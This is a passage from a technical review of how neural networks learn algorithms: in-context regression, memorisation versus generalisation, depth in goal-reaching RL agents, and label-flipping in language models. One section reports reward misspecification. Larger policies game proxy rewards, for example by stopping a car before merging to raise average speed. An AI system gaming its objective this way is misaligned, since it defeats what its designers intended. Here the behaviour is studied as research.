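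Akyürek and colleagues also trained small separate networks, called probes, to recover intermediate results from a trained network's activations on four-dimensional problems. The probes could recover the sum of yᵢxᵢ, which both gradient descent and the direct formula use, starting around layer 7, and the least-squares coefficients starting around layer 12. This order fits either method, and a probe can recover a value that the network itself never uses.

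Proofs show that transformers can run these methods, but not that training finds them. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that L + 1 layers can approximate L gradient steps on a broad class of problems, with an error that grows only linearly with L. The proof replaces attention's softmax, which makes the weights sum to one, with a simpler function.

They also showed that one network can use different methods on different prompts. They trained a single transformer on regression problems with two noise levels, which call for different ridge penalties, and its error was close to the best possible on both. Transformers trained on only one level did worse on the other. A label such as "ridge regression" may therefore describe a network's average behaviour rather than a fixed procedure.

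### When extra layers help

If each layer is one gradient step, extra layers should help only when one step is not enough. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) found that, for a simplified transformer, whether one step is enough depends on how the inputs vary from prompt to prompt. Their transformer has no MLP blocks, and its attention skips the step that turns match scores into weights summing to one.

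When inputs vary equally in all directions, a trained network with L layers behaves like L gradient steps with the best possible step size. Let r be the number of prompt pairs per input dimension. Without noise, infinitely many layers leave a share 1 − r of the error when r is below 1, and none when r is 1 or more. One layer leaves 1/(1 + r), which is half of the error at r = 1 and 9% at r = 10. The paper prints 1/(1 + r)² for one layer, but its general formula gives 1/(1 + r), and the printed version would make one layer better than infinitely many on short prompts. Depth helps with short prompts and becomes unnecessary as prompts get longer.

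Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and this pattern is the same in every prompt. On a long prompt, a gradient step of size 1 removes all the error in the first direction but only a tenth of it in the second. Because the pattern is fixed, the network can store a step size of 10 for the second direction in its weights and remove all the error in one layer, so extra depth again doesn't help on long prompts.

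This solution is a shortcut that fails when the pattern changes, and the error then rises at every depth. The formula implies that adding layers can make the error worse. If the variance in some direction is three times what it was in training, each layer overshoots and doubles the error in that direction.

When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and those directions change with every prompt, the network cannot store the right step size for each direction. Training therefore leads to ordinary gradient descent with one step size for all directions. In the example above, ten layers leave 35% of the error in the second direction, and 50 layers leave 0.5%. Extra depth helps here however long the prompt is.

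For this third case, Bordelon and colleagues derived a formula for the error when the variance falls off as a power law from one direction to the next:

error ≈ A × (training steps)^(−β/(2+β)) + B × width^(−νβ) + C × depth^(−β) + D × pairs^(−νβ)

Here ν measures how steeply the variance falls off, β describes how the rule's coefficients are spread over the directions, and A to D are constants. Width and depth have separate terms, so increasing one eventually stops helping if the other is fixed. For a given amount of computation, the best depth grows in proportion to width^ν. If ν is 2, the best depth quadruples when the width doubles. Two networks with the same parameter count can therefore have quite different errors.

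Akyürek and colleagues used inputs from the first case, where depth matters only for short prompts, and they measured their phases on short prompts. The theory covers only linear regression, but Bordelon and colleagues also trained transformers with ordinary attention, and depth helped them too.

### Mixtures of Markov chains

In the regression problems above, the rule is new in every sequence. If the rules come from a fixed set, a network can also memorise the set, and its size then has a different effect. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studies this with Markov chains, random sequences where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains with ten states each, and the network had to predict the next state.

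The candidates were the four predictors from the first section, which either memorise or generalise and use either state frequencies or transitions. The generalising predictor that uses transitions (transition counting, for short) estimates

chance that j follows i = (1 + times j followed i) / (10 + times i occurred)

If state 3 has occurred 40 times and state 7 followed it 12 times, the estimate is 13/50, or 26%.

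Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the predictors apart. They shuffled the prompt, which hurts only a network that uses the order of the states. They also gave the network sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of newly drawn chains, as they should be if the network has memorised the training chains.

The two-layer networks memorised when there were few training chains, and learned transition counting and kept it when there were very many. With an intermediate number, they learned transition counting but slowly returned to memorising as training continued, because memorising gives slightly better predictions on the training chains. Their accuracy on new chains got worse while the training loss was still falling.

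Wider networks memorised more. At the standard width of 64, networks learned transition counting when trained on at least 64 chains, but at width 256 they needed 1,024. A wider network can also run transition counting, so Park and colleagues conclude that it learns the memorising predictors relatively faster.

This result depends on how long each network trains. Park and colleagues gave every network the same amount of computation, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A network four times as wide has about 16 times as many parameters, so it gets about a sixteenth of the steps. When they instead trained every width for 10,000 steps, the result reversed, and wider networks did better on new chains. Louis Kirsch and colleagues reported a similar benefit of size in 2022, which Park and colleagues argue came from comparing networks after equal numbers of steps. Equal steps favour large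 networks, which learn more per step, but equal computation gives them much less training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

The MLP blocks seem to cause much of the effect. With MLP blocks a quarter as wide as the stream, instead of four times as wide, transition counting appeared with only 32 chains. With blocks 16 times as wide, it never appeared with 64 chains. Changing the number of attention heads to 1 or 16 made little difference. Park and colleagues could also partly reconstruct the training chains from individual MLP neurons. In a network trained on four chains, the reconstruction error was 0.09 for those chains and 0.17 for chains outside the training set. With 2,048 chains, where the network used transition counting, the two errors were almost the same.

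### A balance of fit and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues proposed a formula in 2025 for when a network switches between the two kinds of predictor. Their settings include a version of the regression task in which the coefficients come from a fixed set of rules, so the network can either memorise the set or use ridge regression. They treat training as a weighing of evidence:

log odds of memorising = c × T^p × (loss advantage of memorising) − ln 2 × (K_mem^q − K_gen^q)

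T is the number of training steps, and K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two predictors, estimated from the compressed size of the code and data each one needs. The researchers fit c, p and q to the network's predictions, with p between 0 and 1. Log odds of 0 give the two predictors equal weight, and log odds of 2 give the memorising predictor 88% of the weight.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The memorising predictor usually has a lower loss on the training data, so the first term grows with T until it outweighs the complexity term and the network switches to memorising. A larger set of rules delays this switch because it makes the memorising predictor more complex and reduces its advantage.

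When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the MLP blocks, the fitted q fell exponentially, so wider networks behaved as if complexity were penalised less. In a made-up example with K_mem = 10,000 bits, K_gen = 1,000 bits and p = 0.5, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.4 shrinks K_mem^q − K_gen^q from 68 to 24, and the switch to memorising comes about eight times sooner.

In the regression task, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on average, with only three fitted numbers per map of training length against number of rules. But it captures the effect of width with a fitted number, so it describes how wider networks behave without explaining why complexity should be penalized less in them. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they assume a link between a predictor's compressed size and its complexity for a transformer, and that they considered only two predictors.

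### How long in-context learning lasts

The return to memorising happens on other tasks too. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks on prompts with eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one image to label. Some of the eight showed the same character as the last image, so the network could copy their label. Each character also had the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it instead. (Pretrained language models face a related choice when the labels in a prompt contradict what the words normally mean.)

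To find out whether a network was using copying or memory, the researchers gave it prompts with randomly reassigned labels, which only copying can solve, and prompts with no matching character, which only memory can solve. In a network with 12 layers and width 64, copying appeared early and then gradually disappeared over tens of millions of training steps, while the training loss fell throughout.

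Depth had no consistent effect on copying. Copying disappeared at a similar rate in networks of different depths, and accuracy on the copying test peaked lower with 18 layers than with 12. Each experiment used only two random starts, so small effects of depth could have gone unnoticed.

In wider networks, copying reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. Singh and colleagues suspected that copying and memorising compete for space in the residual stream, and tested this with data that allowed only one of them. Extra width consistently helped networks that had to memorise, but not networks that had to copy. The researchers conclude that width probably preserves copying by reducing the competition rather than by making copying easier to learn.

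This seems to contradict Park and colleagues' finding that wider networks memorised more. The two studies compared sizes differently. Singh and colleagues trained most networks for 50 million steps regardless of size, and comparing networks at equal steps also favoured wide ones in Park and colleagues' experiments. The tasks also differ, because copying a label doesn't require estimating probabilities. Training one set of networks under both comparison rules, widening the residual stream and the MLP blocks separately, would show which difference matters.

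The studies agree more closely about the MLP blocks. When Singh and colleagues applied weight decay only to the MLP blocks, or only to the part of the network that processes the images, copying lasted longer. Applying it only to attention did not help. With a suitable amount of weight decay on the whole network, copying did not decline during the training they ran, which suggests copying needs smaller weights than memorising does. Varma and colleagues explain grokking the same way, but in Singh's experiments the network starts with the more general solution and loses it if nothing penalises large weights.

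## Depth and the behaviours of trained agents

In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent, such as a simulated robot, and improves by trial and error. At every time step, the network takes the agent's state as input (for a robot, mostly the positions and speeds of its joints) and outputs an action. Researchers call this mapping a policy. The learned algorithm is a way of acting rather than a formula, so unlike in regression, there is no textbook method to compare it with. Distinguishing tests still work, because we can watch what the agent does.

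Designers usually write a reward, a number that grades each step an agent takes. In the goal-reaching setting, the agent instead gets only a goal, such as a spot on the floor, which it has to reach and stay at. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used this setting to train networks with up to 1,024 layers. Earlier work mostly used two to five layers.

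### Learning without a reward

Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which judges actions. The critic has two networks. One turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a goal. The critic's score for an action is

score = −distance(list for the state and action, list for the goal)

For training, the critic gets a state and action from a past attempt, a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt, and states from other attempts. It has to pick out the state that belongs to the same attempt:

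loss = −log [exp(score of the right state) / sum of exp(score) over all candidate states]

If the right state is at distance 1 and two wrong ones are at distance 3, the right one gets 79% of the total and the loss is 0.24. The actor then learns to choose actions that score highly for its goal. Training needs no reward, because the critic can learn from whatever state an attempt reaches, even if the attempt fails.

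The ten tasks run in a physics simulator. A four-legged "ant" runs through mazes, a humanoid walks to a target in the open or around walls, and a robot arm moves objects. The measure of success is time at goal, the number of steps out of 1,000 that the agent or the object spends near the goal.

### What made the depth trainable

Wang and colleagues combined three known components: residual connections around every four layers, layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a standard mean and spread, and Swish, a smooth replacement for the usual nonlinear function. Performance was much worse without layer normalisation, and depth helped much less with the usual function. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that, when networks learned to predict how their surroundings change, those without layer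 normalisation failed to train effectively and a smooth function worked much better.

Wang and colleagues used 1,024 layers only for the critic, and only on one task, a humanoid maze with a U-shaped corridor. They kept the actor at 512 layers because its loss exploded at 1,024. Training took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for a four-layer network.

### New behaviours at greater depth

The main comparison covers depths from 4 to 64. These are seven of the ten tasks:

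| Task | Time at goal, 4 layers | Time at goal, 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25× |
| Humanoid, open floor | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× |

The paper's headline claim is that deeper networks score 2 to 50 times higher than shallow ones. The largest ratios come from tasks where the shallow networks scored almost nothing. Even after a 1,051-fold gain, the humanoid spends 94% of the episode away from its goal.

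Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers for the ant in the big maze and 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. On the open floor, a humanoid with a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself at the target, while one with 16 layers walked to it upright. In the U-shaped maze, a humanoid with 64 layers collapsed while trying to get around the wall. With 256 layers, it levered itself over the wall, or sat on top and wriggled across.

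These jumps may be less abrupt than they look. Each depth was double the previous one, so a steep but gradual improvement between two depths would look like a jump. A humanoid that falls just short of the target also scores no time at goal, so its balance can improve steadily before the score suddenly rises. Wang and colleagues describe the behaviours from watching the agents but don't report how often each one occurred.

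### Width, and where depth did not help

Wider networks also did better. But on all three tasks that compared the two, an eight-layer network of width 256 beat even a four-layer network of width 2,048. On the humanoid task, each deeper network had about half a million weights and each wider one about 13 million. The paper says that parameter count grows linearly with width and quadratically with depth, but the reverse is true. Wang and colleagues list a single learning rate for all networks instead of retuning it at each width, so the comparison may understate the benefit of width.

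The gains from depth depended heavily on the training method. Three standard methods that train a network partly on its own later predictions either gained nothing beyond four layers or got worse. When the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance on two of three tasks and slightly improved it on the third.

On the two humanoid mazes, the 64-layer agents never overtook SAC, one of the three standard methods, which used a network of ordinary size. SAC trained in 3 and 9 hours, while the deep agents took 47 and 50. An agent can therefore reach that level of performance on these tasks without great depth, although contrastive learning seems to need it.

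### Straight lines and routes

The ant's U4 maze helps distinguish between procedures because the ant has to start by moving away from its goal. The four-layer critic gave high scores to places near the start, just across a wall from the goal, as if it were measuring straight-line distance. The 64-layer critic's scores followed the corridor. The deeper critic seems to use a different procedure, because a better estimate of straight-line distance would still lead the ant into the wall.

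A deeper network could do better because it explores more and so collects better data, or because it learns more from the same data. Wang and colleagues separated these two effects by having one network collect all the experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. So depth helps with both exploration and learning, and neither benefit is enough alone.

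They also trained ants only on goals at most 3 units away and tested them on goals up to 6 units away. Four-layer networks reached only the easiest of the three test goals, 16-layer networks had moderate success, and 64-layer networks sometimes reached the hardest. The deep networks had to combine short trips into a longer one they had not been trained on.

### Shallower networks catch up

Several groups have since tested depth on the same kind of tasks and confirmed that it helps contrastive learning, but the gains often stop after relatively few layers. In *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2026), standard agents improved beyond 16 layers on only one of four tasks, the humanoid on an open floor.

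Klein and colleagues also found that they could replace much of the depth by measuring the critic's distances in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which distances behave somewhat like distances along the branches of a tree. Routes through a maze have a similar structure over long distances. In the humanoid's U-shaped maze, their 64-layer agent spent 240 steps at the goal, against about 100 for the 1,024-layer agent, whose result they took from the earlier paper. The 1,024-layer score is lower than the 159 steps for 64 layers in the table above, so the earlier paper's two scores probably come from different set-ups. On the open floor, where the shortest route is a straight line, hyperbolic distances made agents worse.

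Klein and colleagues' standard 16-layer humanoid also vaulted the wall, although it fell on landing. They interpret the vault as an attempt to go straight to the goal rather than a new skill. On this interpretation, the 256-layer agent in the earlier study followed the same plan as the 16-layer agent but carried it out better, whereas an agent that walks around the wall follows a different plan.

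Two other changes reduced the depth needed. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trained networks on sequences of three actions instead of single actions, and a 2-layer network then did about as well as a standard 16-layer one in the ant's hardest maze. In *ANCRe* (2026), a 16-layer network with rearranged connections between its layers matched or beat a 64-layer one on four tasks.

Changing the objective had a similar effect. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, point out that standard contrastive training gives an attempt that ends in a fall as much weight as a long, stable one. The share of an attempt's future that survives until the fall is

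survival share = 1 − 0.99^(steps before the fall)

which is about 10% for a fall after 10 steps and 99% for one after 500. Standard training rescales both to 100%, so an action that leads to a quick fall can look as good as a safe one. After correcting for this, 8-layer networks matched or beat uncorrected 64-layer ones on every task in the depth comparison. More depth still helped the corrected agents, up to 8 to 16 layers on the easier ant tasks and up to 256 in the humanoid's U-shaped maze. Li and colleagues had made the robots more likely to fall by reducing friction, which probably made the correction matter more.

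Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, showed most clearly that depth makes an agent better at whichever behaviour its objective favours. They first trained a humanoid to reach its goal as quickly as possible. Its success rate rose from under 40% with 4 layers to 100% with 32, but its time at goal stayed near zero at every depth because it lunged at the target and fell. When they changed the objective to staying at the goal for 32 steps in a row, the humanoid slowed down as it arrived, and its time at goal rose with depth to nearly 600 steps.

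### Larger policies and a misspecified reward

The lunging humanoid satisfied its objective but did not do what its designers wanted. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how this kind of mismatch changes with the size of the policy. They trained agents on a proxy reward, the one the designer wrote, and then measured the true reward, which reflects what the designer intended. They varied the networks' width and depth, changing the parameter count by two to four orders of magnitude depending on the task.

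| Task | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Did the true reward fall? | Abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid restrictions | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
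| Covid restrictions | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the third traffic task, the policy controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. Smaller policies merged and slowed the other cars slightly, but larger ones stopped the car before it merged. Stopping can raise the average speed, and so the reward, even though the car's passengers never arrive. Suppose 19 cars are driving at 30 metres per second. If a 20th car merges and slows them all to 28, the average is 28. If it stays stopped, the average is 28.5.

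In the Covid simulation, larger policies tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which the proxy rewards, but a government loses political support when it imposes restrictions while hospitals look quiet. In the insulin task, larger policies reduced the patient's risk by giving more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues use, avoiding one emergency visit saves $1,350, enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin at $0.32 each, but the larger policies' treatment still cost more overall.

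Larger policies do not always do worse on the true reward. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, larger policies flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the game. Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward, so they were not obviously bad. Only average speed in the merging task correlated negatively.

Factors other than size also made the mismatch worse. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward at a fixed network size while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. This suggests that size matters mainly because larger policies find better ways to score on the proxy. Pan and colleagues varied width and depth together, so their results don't separate the effects of the two.

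### A different policy or the same one done better?

Merging and stopping are different policies in terms of behaviour. But stopping a car is about the simplest thing a policy can do, so the small networks probably could represent it but did not learn it. The insulin policies differ mostly in degree, since the larger ones gave more of the same drug and their true reward fell gradually.

The merging policies may also differ less than the abrupt drop suggests. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions, step by step, with those of a trusted small policy, which for this task had one hidden layer of four neurons. Detectors based on the average difference ranked a harmful policy above an acceptable one only 53% to 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A detector based on how much the difference varied over the drive did so 71% of the time. These results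 would fit policies that act alike for most of the drive and differ at a few important moments, but the test covered only 23 policies, 7 of them harmful.

For the goal-reaching agents, the scores of the ant's critic are better evidence of a new procedure than the humanoid's acrobatics. The sorting and state-tracking experiments included interventions inside the networks, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues intervened in theirs. Wang and colleagues mention distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, as a way to save computation. It would also test whether depth is needed to carry out a behaviour or only to discover it. If a four-layer network could learn to copy a 256-layer agent, the shallow agents' failures would be due to how they were trained, not to having too few layers to carry out the behaviour.

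## Flipped labels in small and large language models

Unlike a network starting from random weights, a pretrained language model brings knowledge to a new task. When a prompt contains labelled examples, the model can infer the rule from them or rely on its semantic prior, which is what it expects the label words to mean. The two methods usually give the same answer, so since 2023 researchers have swapped the labels in the examples to find out which one a model uses. In most of these tests, larger models follow the examples more closely, but there are several explanations for this, and the models differ in more than size.

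### A prompt with swapped labels

Suppose a prompt contains three labelled film reviews and one without a label:

- *A warm, funny film with a perfect ending.* → negative
- *Two hours of my life that I won't get back.* → positive
- *The cast is wonderful and the script sparkles.* → negative
- *Dull, loud and far too long.* → ?

A model that follows the examples answers "positive", because the other bad review has that label, while a model that goes by the meaning of the words answers "negative". With ordinary labels both answer "negative", so only the swapped version distinguishes them.

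Experimenters usually still score answers against the ordinary meaning of the labels, so accuracy well below 50% shows that the model follows the examples. A model that gets 90% with ordinary labels would get 10% if it reversed all its answers. A score near 50% is ambiguous, because the model could be guessing, or it could be following the examples on some tasks and the word meanings on others.

A related test replaces the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" for bad reviews and "bar" for good ones. The semantic prior doesn't help with these labels, so a model can only do better than chance by learning the mapping from the examples. This is easier than the swapped version because the model doesn't have to override its prior.

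### What changed with size in 2023

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) ran both tests on five families of models. These were OpenAI's GPT-3 (about 350 million to 175 billion parameters), InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) and Flan-PaLM. OpenAI has not published the sizes of InstructGPT and Codex. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions.

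The prompts had 16 examples per label, or 32 for a two-label task. The swapped-label test covered six two-label datasets with 100 questions each. In every family, the larger models did better with ordinary labels. As the share of swapped labels rose, the smaller models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and that of the largest ones fell steeply, though not in every family:

| Models | Accuracy when every label is swapped |
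|---|---|
| GPT-3, all sizes | Down to about 50%, not below |
| PaLM | Down to 31% |
| Flan-PaLM, all sizes | No lower than about 50% |
| text-davinci-002 (the largest InstructGPT model) | 22.5% |

With ordinary labels, text-davinci-002 got 90.3%, so a perfect reversal would have given 9.7%. It followed the swapped labels on 77.5% of questions.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a semantic prior emerges with scale. They count all the GPT-3 models as small, including the one with 175 billion parameters, because they behave alike on this test. Their definition of "small" therefore depends partly on the behaviour that size is supposed to explain.

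With unrelated labels, accuracy fell much more in small models than in large ones, and extra examples helped large models more. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did no better than guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter version did much better. The same pattern appeared in a task without language, where the prompt listed points with 16 coordinates and labelled each by whether it lay above or below a hidden threshold. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 percentage points on this task, and the smaller ones by at most 9.

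Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM with unrelated labels, by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters, but was worse at following swapped labels. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the model's use of both examples and word meanings, especially word meanings.

### Recognising a task or learning it

Examples in a prompt can show a model which familiar task to do and what form the answer should take, which researchers call task recognition. They can also supply the mapping from inputs to labels, which is called task learning. Sewon Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that giving the examples random labels hardly lowered accuracy, which suggests that the models were mostly recognising tasks. Lu and colleagues found their results consistent with this for models up to the largest GPT-3, so the change with size could be a move from task recognition to task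 learning.

A more recent experiment suggests that both happen in the same model. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models on prompts with 12 examples. The tasks included telling sentences about animals from sentences about food, and English from Spanish. For each prompt they measured

margin = log(probability of the label that fits the examples) − log(probability of the other label)

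With ordinary labels, the examples and the word meanings push the margin the same way. With swapped labels they oppose each other. If the two contributions simply add up,

margin with ordinary labels = example part + meaning part

margin with swapped labels = example part − meaning part

so half the sum of the two margins gives the example part, and half the difference gives the meaning part.

| Qwen3 model | Layers | Example part | Meaning part | Margin with swapped labels |
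|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28 | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 28 | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 36 | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 36 | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

The larger models follow the swapped labels even though their semantic prior is stronger. From the smallest model to the largest, the effect of the labels' meaning grew 2.6 times, but the effect of the examples grew 3.6 times. A margin of −0.03 means the two labels are about equally likely, and a margin of +1.05 means the label that fits the examples is about 2.9 times as likely as the other. The 1.7-billion model's margin was too small to distinguish from zero. With invented labels, the margin rose steadily from 0.32 to 2.43, without the jump that Lu and colleagues saw on some tasks.

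Gao and Gao also looked at how the models use the examples, mainly in the 4-billion version. Attention heads in the middle layers write into each label's position which kind of sentence came before it. At the question, heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the kind of the new sentence with the stored ones and copy the labels of those that match. The models seem to look up the answer without any step that resembles gradient descent, unlike the regression networks that fit coefficients to their prompts.

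They then removed heads in the upper part of each of the four models, one at a time. All four models had readers, whose removal lowered the margin, and "brakes", whose removal raised it. So a model with 0.6 billion parameters already contains the lookup. This evidence suggests that the size trend in flipped-label tests comes from a shift in the balance between using the lookup and using the word meanings, rather than from larger models learning a new procedure.

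The experiment is less informative about what shifts the balance. Gao and Gao emphasise the brakes that hold down the meaning part, because their combined effect rose with each increase in model size, along with the swapped-label margin (1.7, 2.1, 3.6 and 4.0). But the readers' combined effect also rose each time, from 2.1 to 5.9, and with only four models, any quantity that grows with size would match this pattern. These totals are also sums of the effects of removing single heads, which may not equal the effect of removing the heads together.

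Instruction tuning did not make the 4-billion-parameter model worse at following swapped labels. It multiplied both parts by about 2.5, to 7.30 and 6.75, raising the margin with swapped labels from +0.35 to +0.55. The difference from Flan-PaLM could come from the type of further training, the size of the model or the tasks.

### Adding up evidence against a prior

Another way to describe the competition is as a running total. The model starts with a strong expectation that "positive" means positive, and each swapped example counts a little against it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write this as

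log odds of following the examples = b + γ × N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b is the starting point (negative when the prior opposes the examples), γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less. Wurgaft's earlier formula for the switch to memorising has the same form, with training steps in the place of examples.

This could produce an apparent difference in ability, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose two models start at log odds of −6 and every example counts the same (α = 0), but each example adds 0.3 to the log odds in one model and 1.0 in the other.

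| Swapped examples in the prompt | Chance of following them at 0.3 each | Chance of following them at 1.0 each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 12% |
| 6 | 1% | 50% |
| 16 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 32 | 97% | over 99.9% |

With 16 examples, one model ignores the swapped labels and the other follows them, but both override their priors when given enough examples. The change can also look abrupt even when the underlying difference is gradual. At 16 examples, raising the evidence per example from 0.3 to 0.45 raises the chance of following the swapped labels from 23% to 77%.

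Diminishing returns make the gap much wider. With α = 0.5, the stronger learner needs 36 examples to reach even odds and the weaker one needs 400, so at 32 examples both would look unable to override their prior. Diminishing returns also seem to occur inside Qwen3, where Gao and Gao found that each reader gives a roughly fixed total attention to the matching examples, so additional examples divide that attention instead of increasing it.

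Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 examples per prompt. Most of their data were yes-or-no questions about a personality the model would not normally express, such as a psychopathic one, answered in that character. They also strengthened or weakened the personality by adding a fixed direction to the model's activations, which in their account shifts b. For strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities. A sentiment task with three reassigned labels gave similar results.

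The formula fits how one model responds to more examples, but it does not show why larger models need fewer of them. Bigelow and colleagues tested three models of similar size, from 7 to 9 billion parameters. The evidence on size comes mainly from Gao and Gao, who found that the example part grew faster with model size than the meaning part, but they used a fixed number of examples.

### An override rate that is always zero

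The number of examples matters for a study that seems to contradict all of this. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using 1, 2, 4 or 8 examples with correct or swapped labels. He concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels, because a measure he calls the semantic override rate was exactly zero in thousands of predictions. He defines it as

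override rate = share of answers that equal both the true label and the label the swapped examples call for

No answer can match both the true label and the swapped one. For a positive review, the true label is "positive" and the swapped label is "negative". A model scores zero whether it reverses every answer, ignores the examples or guesses at random, so the zero score doesn't show what the models learned.

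The share of answers that match the swapped labels is informative. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples:

| Sentiment dataset | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with eight swapped examples | Answers matching the swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4% | 47.4% | 52.6% |

In a two-label task, the shares of answers that match the true labels and the swapped labels always add up to 100%, so a model can follow swapped labels only by giving up accuracy. Krishna Kumar nevertheless reads these figures as incoherent behaviour because the model lost accuracy when it followed the examples.

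Eight swapped examples moved the model from almost always using the ordinary meaning to using it a little under half the time. If we treat the SST-2 figures as probabilities, the log odds of the ordinary label fell from 2.24 to −0.10, or about 0.29 per example. One swapped example reduced use of the ordinary meaning by 5 to 10 points on the sentiment tasks, eight reduced it by more than 40, and the decline was still under way. These results fit a model that was about to follow the swapped labels when the experiment stopped, so they can't establish that it never would. Lu and colleagues used four times as many examples.

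The evidence for a strong prior is better on tasks with three labels. When the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it gave the label consistent with the examples only 24% to 27% of the time, less often than random guessing would. It gave the ordinary label 54% to 59% of the time.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) reach the opposite conclusion for even smaller models. They tested seven models with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: three transformers, two state-space models (which update a running summary of the text instead of attending back to it), and two that combine both designs. When the labels in the examples were consistently swapped, all seven matched the new labels more often than they did without examples, and the transformers improved the most.

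However, the gain is measured from a low starting point. A model that gets 90% on ordinary labels starts at about 10% on swapped ones, so it could gain 30 points and still follow the ordinary meaning on 60% of questions. The study is good evidence that models of this size learn something from swapped examples, whatever their architecture, but not that the examples override the labels' ordinary meaning.

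### Are larger models easier to mislead?

Following flipped labels is useful if the user means to redefine the labels and harmful if the labels are mistakes. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, treat them as mistakes and argue that larger models follow them more because they are more sensitive to noise.

They analysed a one-layer network that does regression on the examples in its prompt, and used the number of input directions it can take into account as its size. They prove that the best small network keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest, while a larger one covers more of them. If the rule depends only on directions that both networks cover, and both trained on long prompts, then

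extra error of the larger network ≈ (extra directions / examples in the prompt) × (variance of the true labels + variance of the label noise)

Suppose the small network covers 2 directions and the large one 10, the prompt has 16 examples, and both variances are 1. The large network's extra error is then 8/16 × 2 = 1, as large as the variance of the true labels. Each additional direction lets the network fit more chance patterns in the prompt as if they were part of the rule. If the rule depends on directions that the small network ignores, the small network can have the larger error. Shi and colleagues also prove a similar result for a two-layer network that learns a parity task, where size is the number of attention heads.

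In their experiments on base and chat Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did better with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the share of swapped labels rose, as in the 2023 study. When the examples also contained irrelevant sentences, the 13-billion model attended mainly to the relevant text, while the 70-billion model attended to both. This comparison involves only two models and no intervention, so it does not show that the extra attention to irrelevant text changes the answers.

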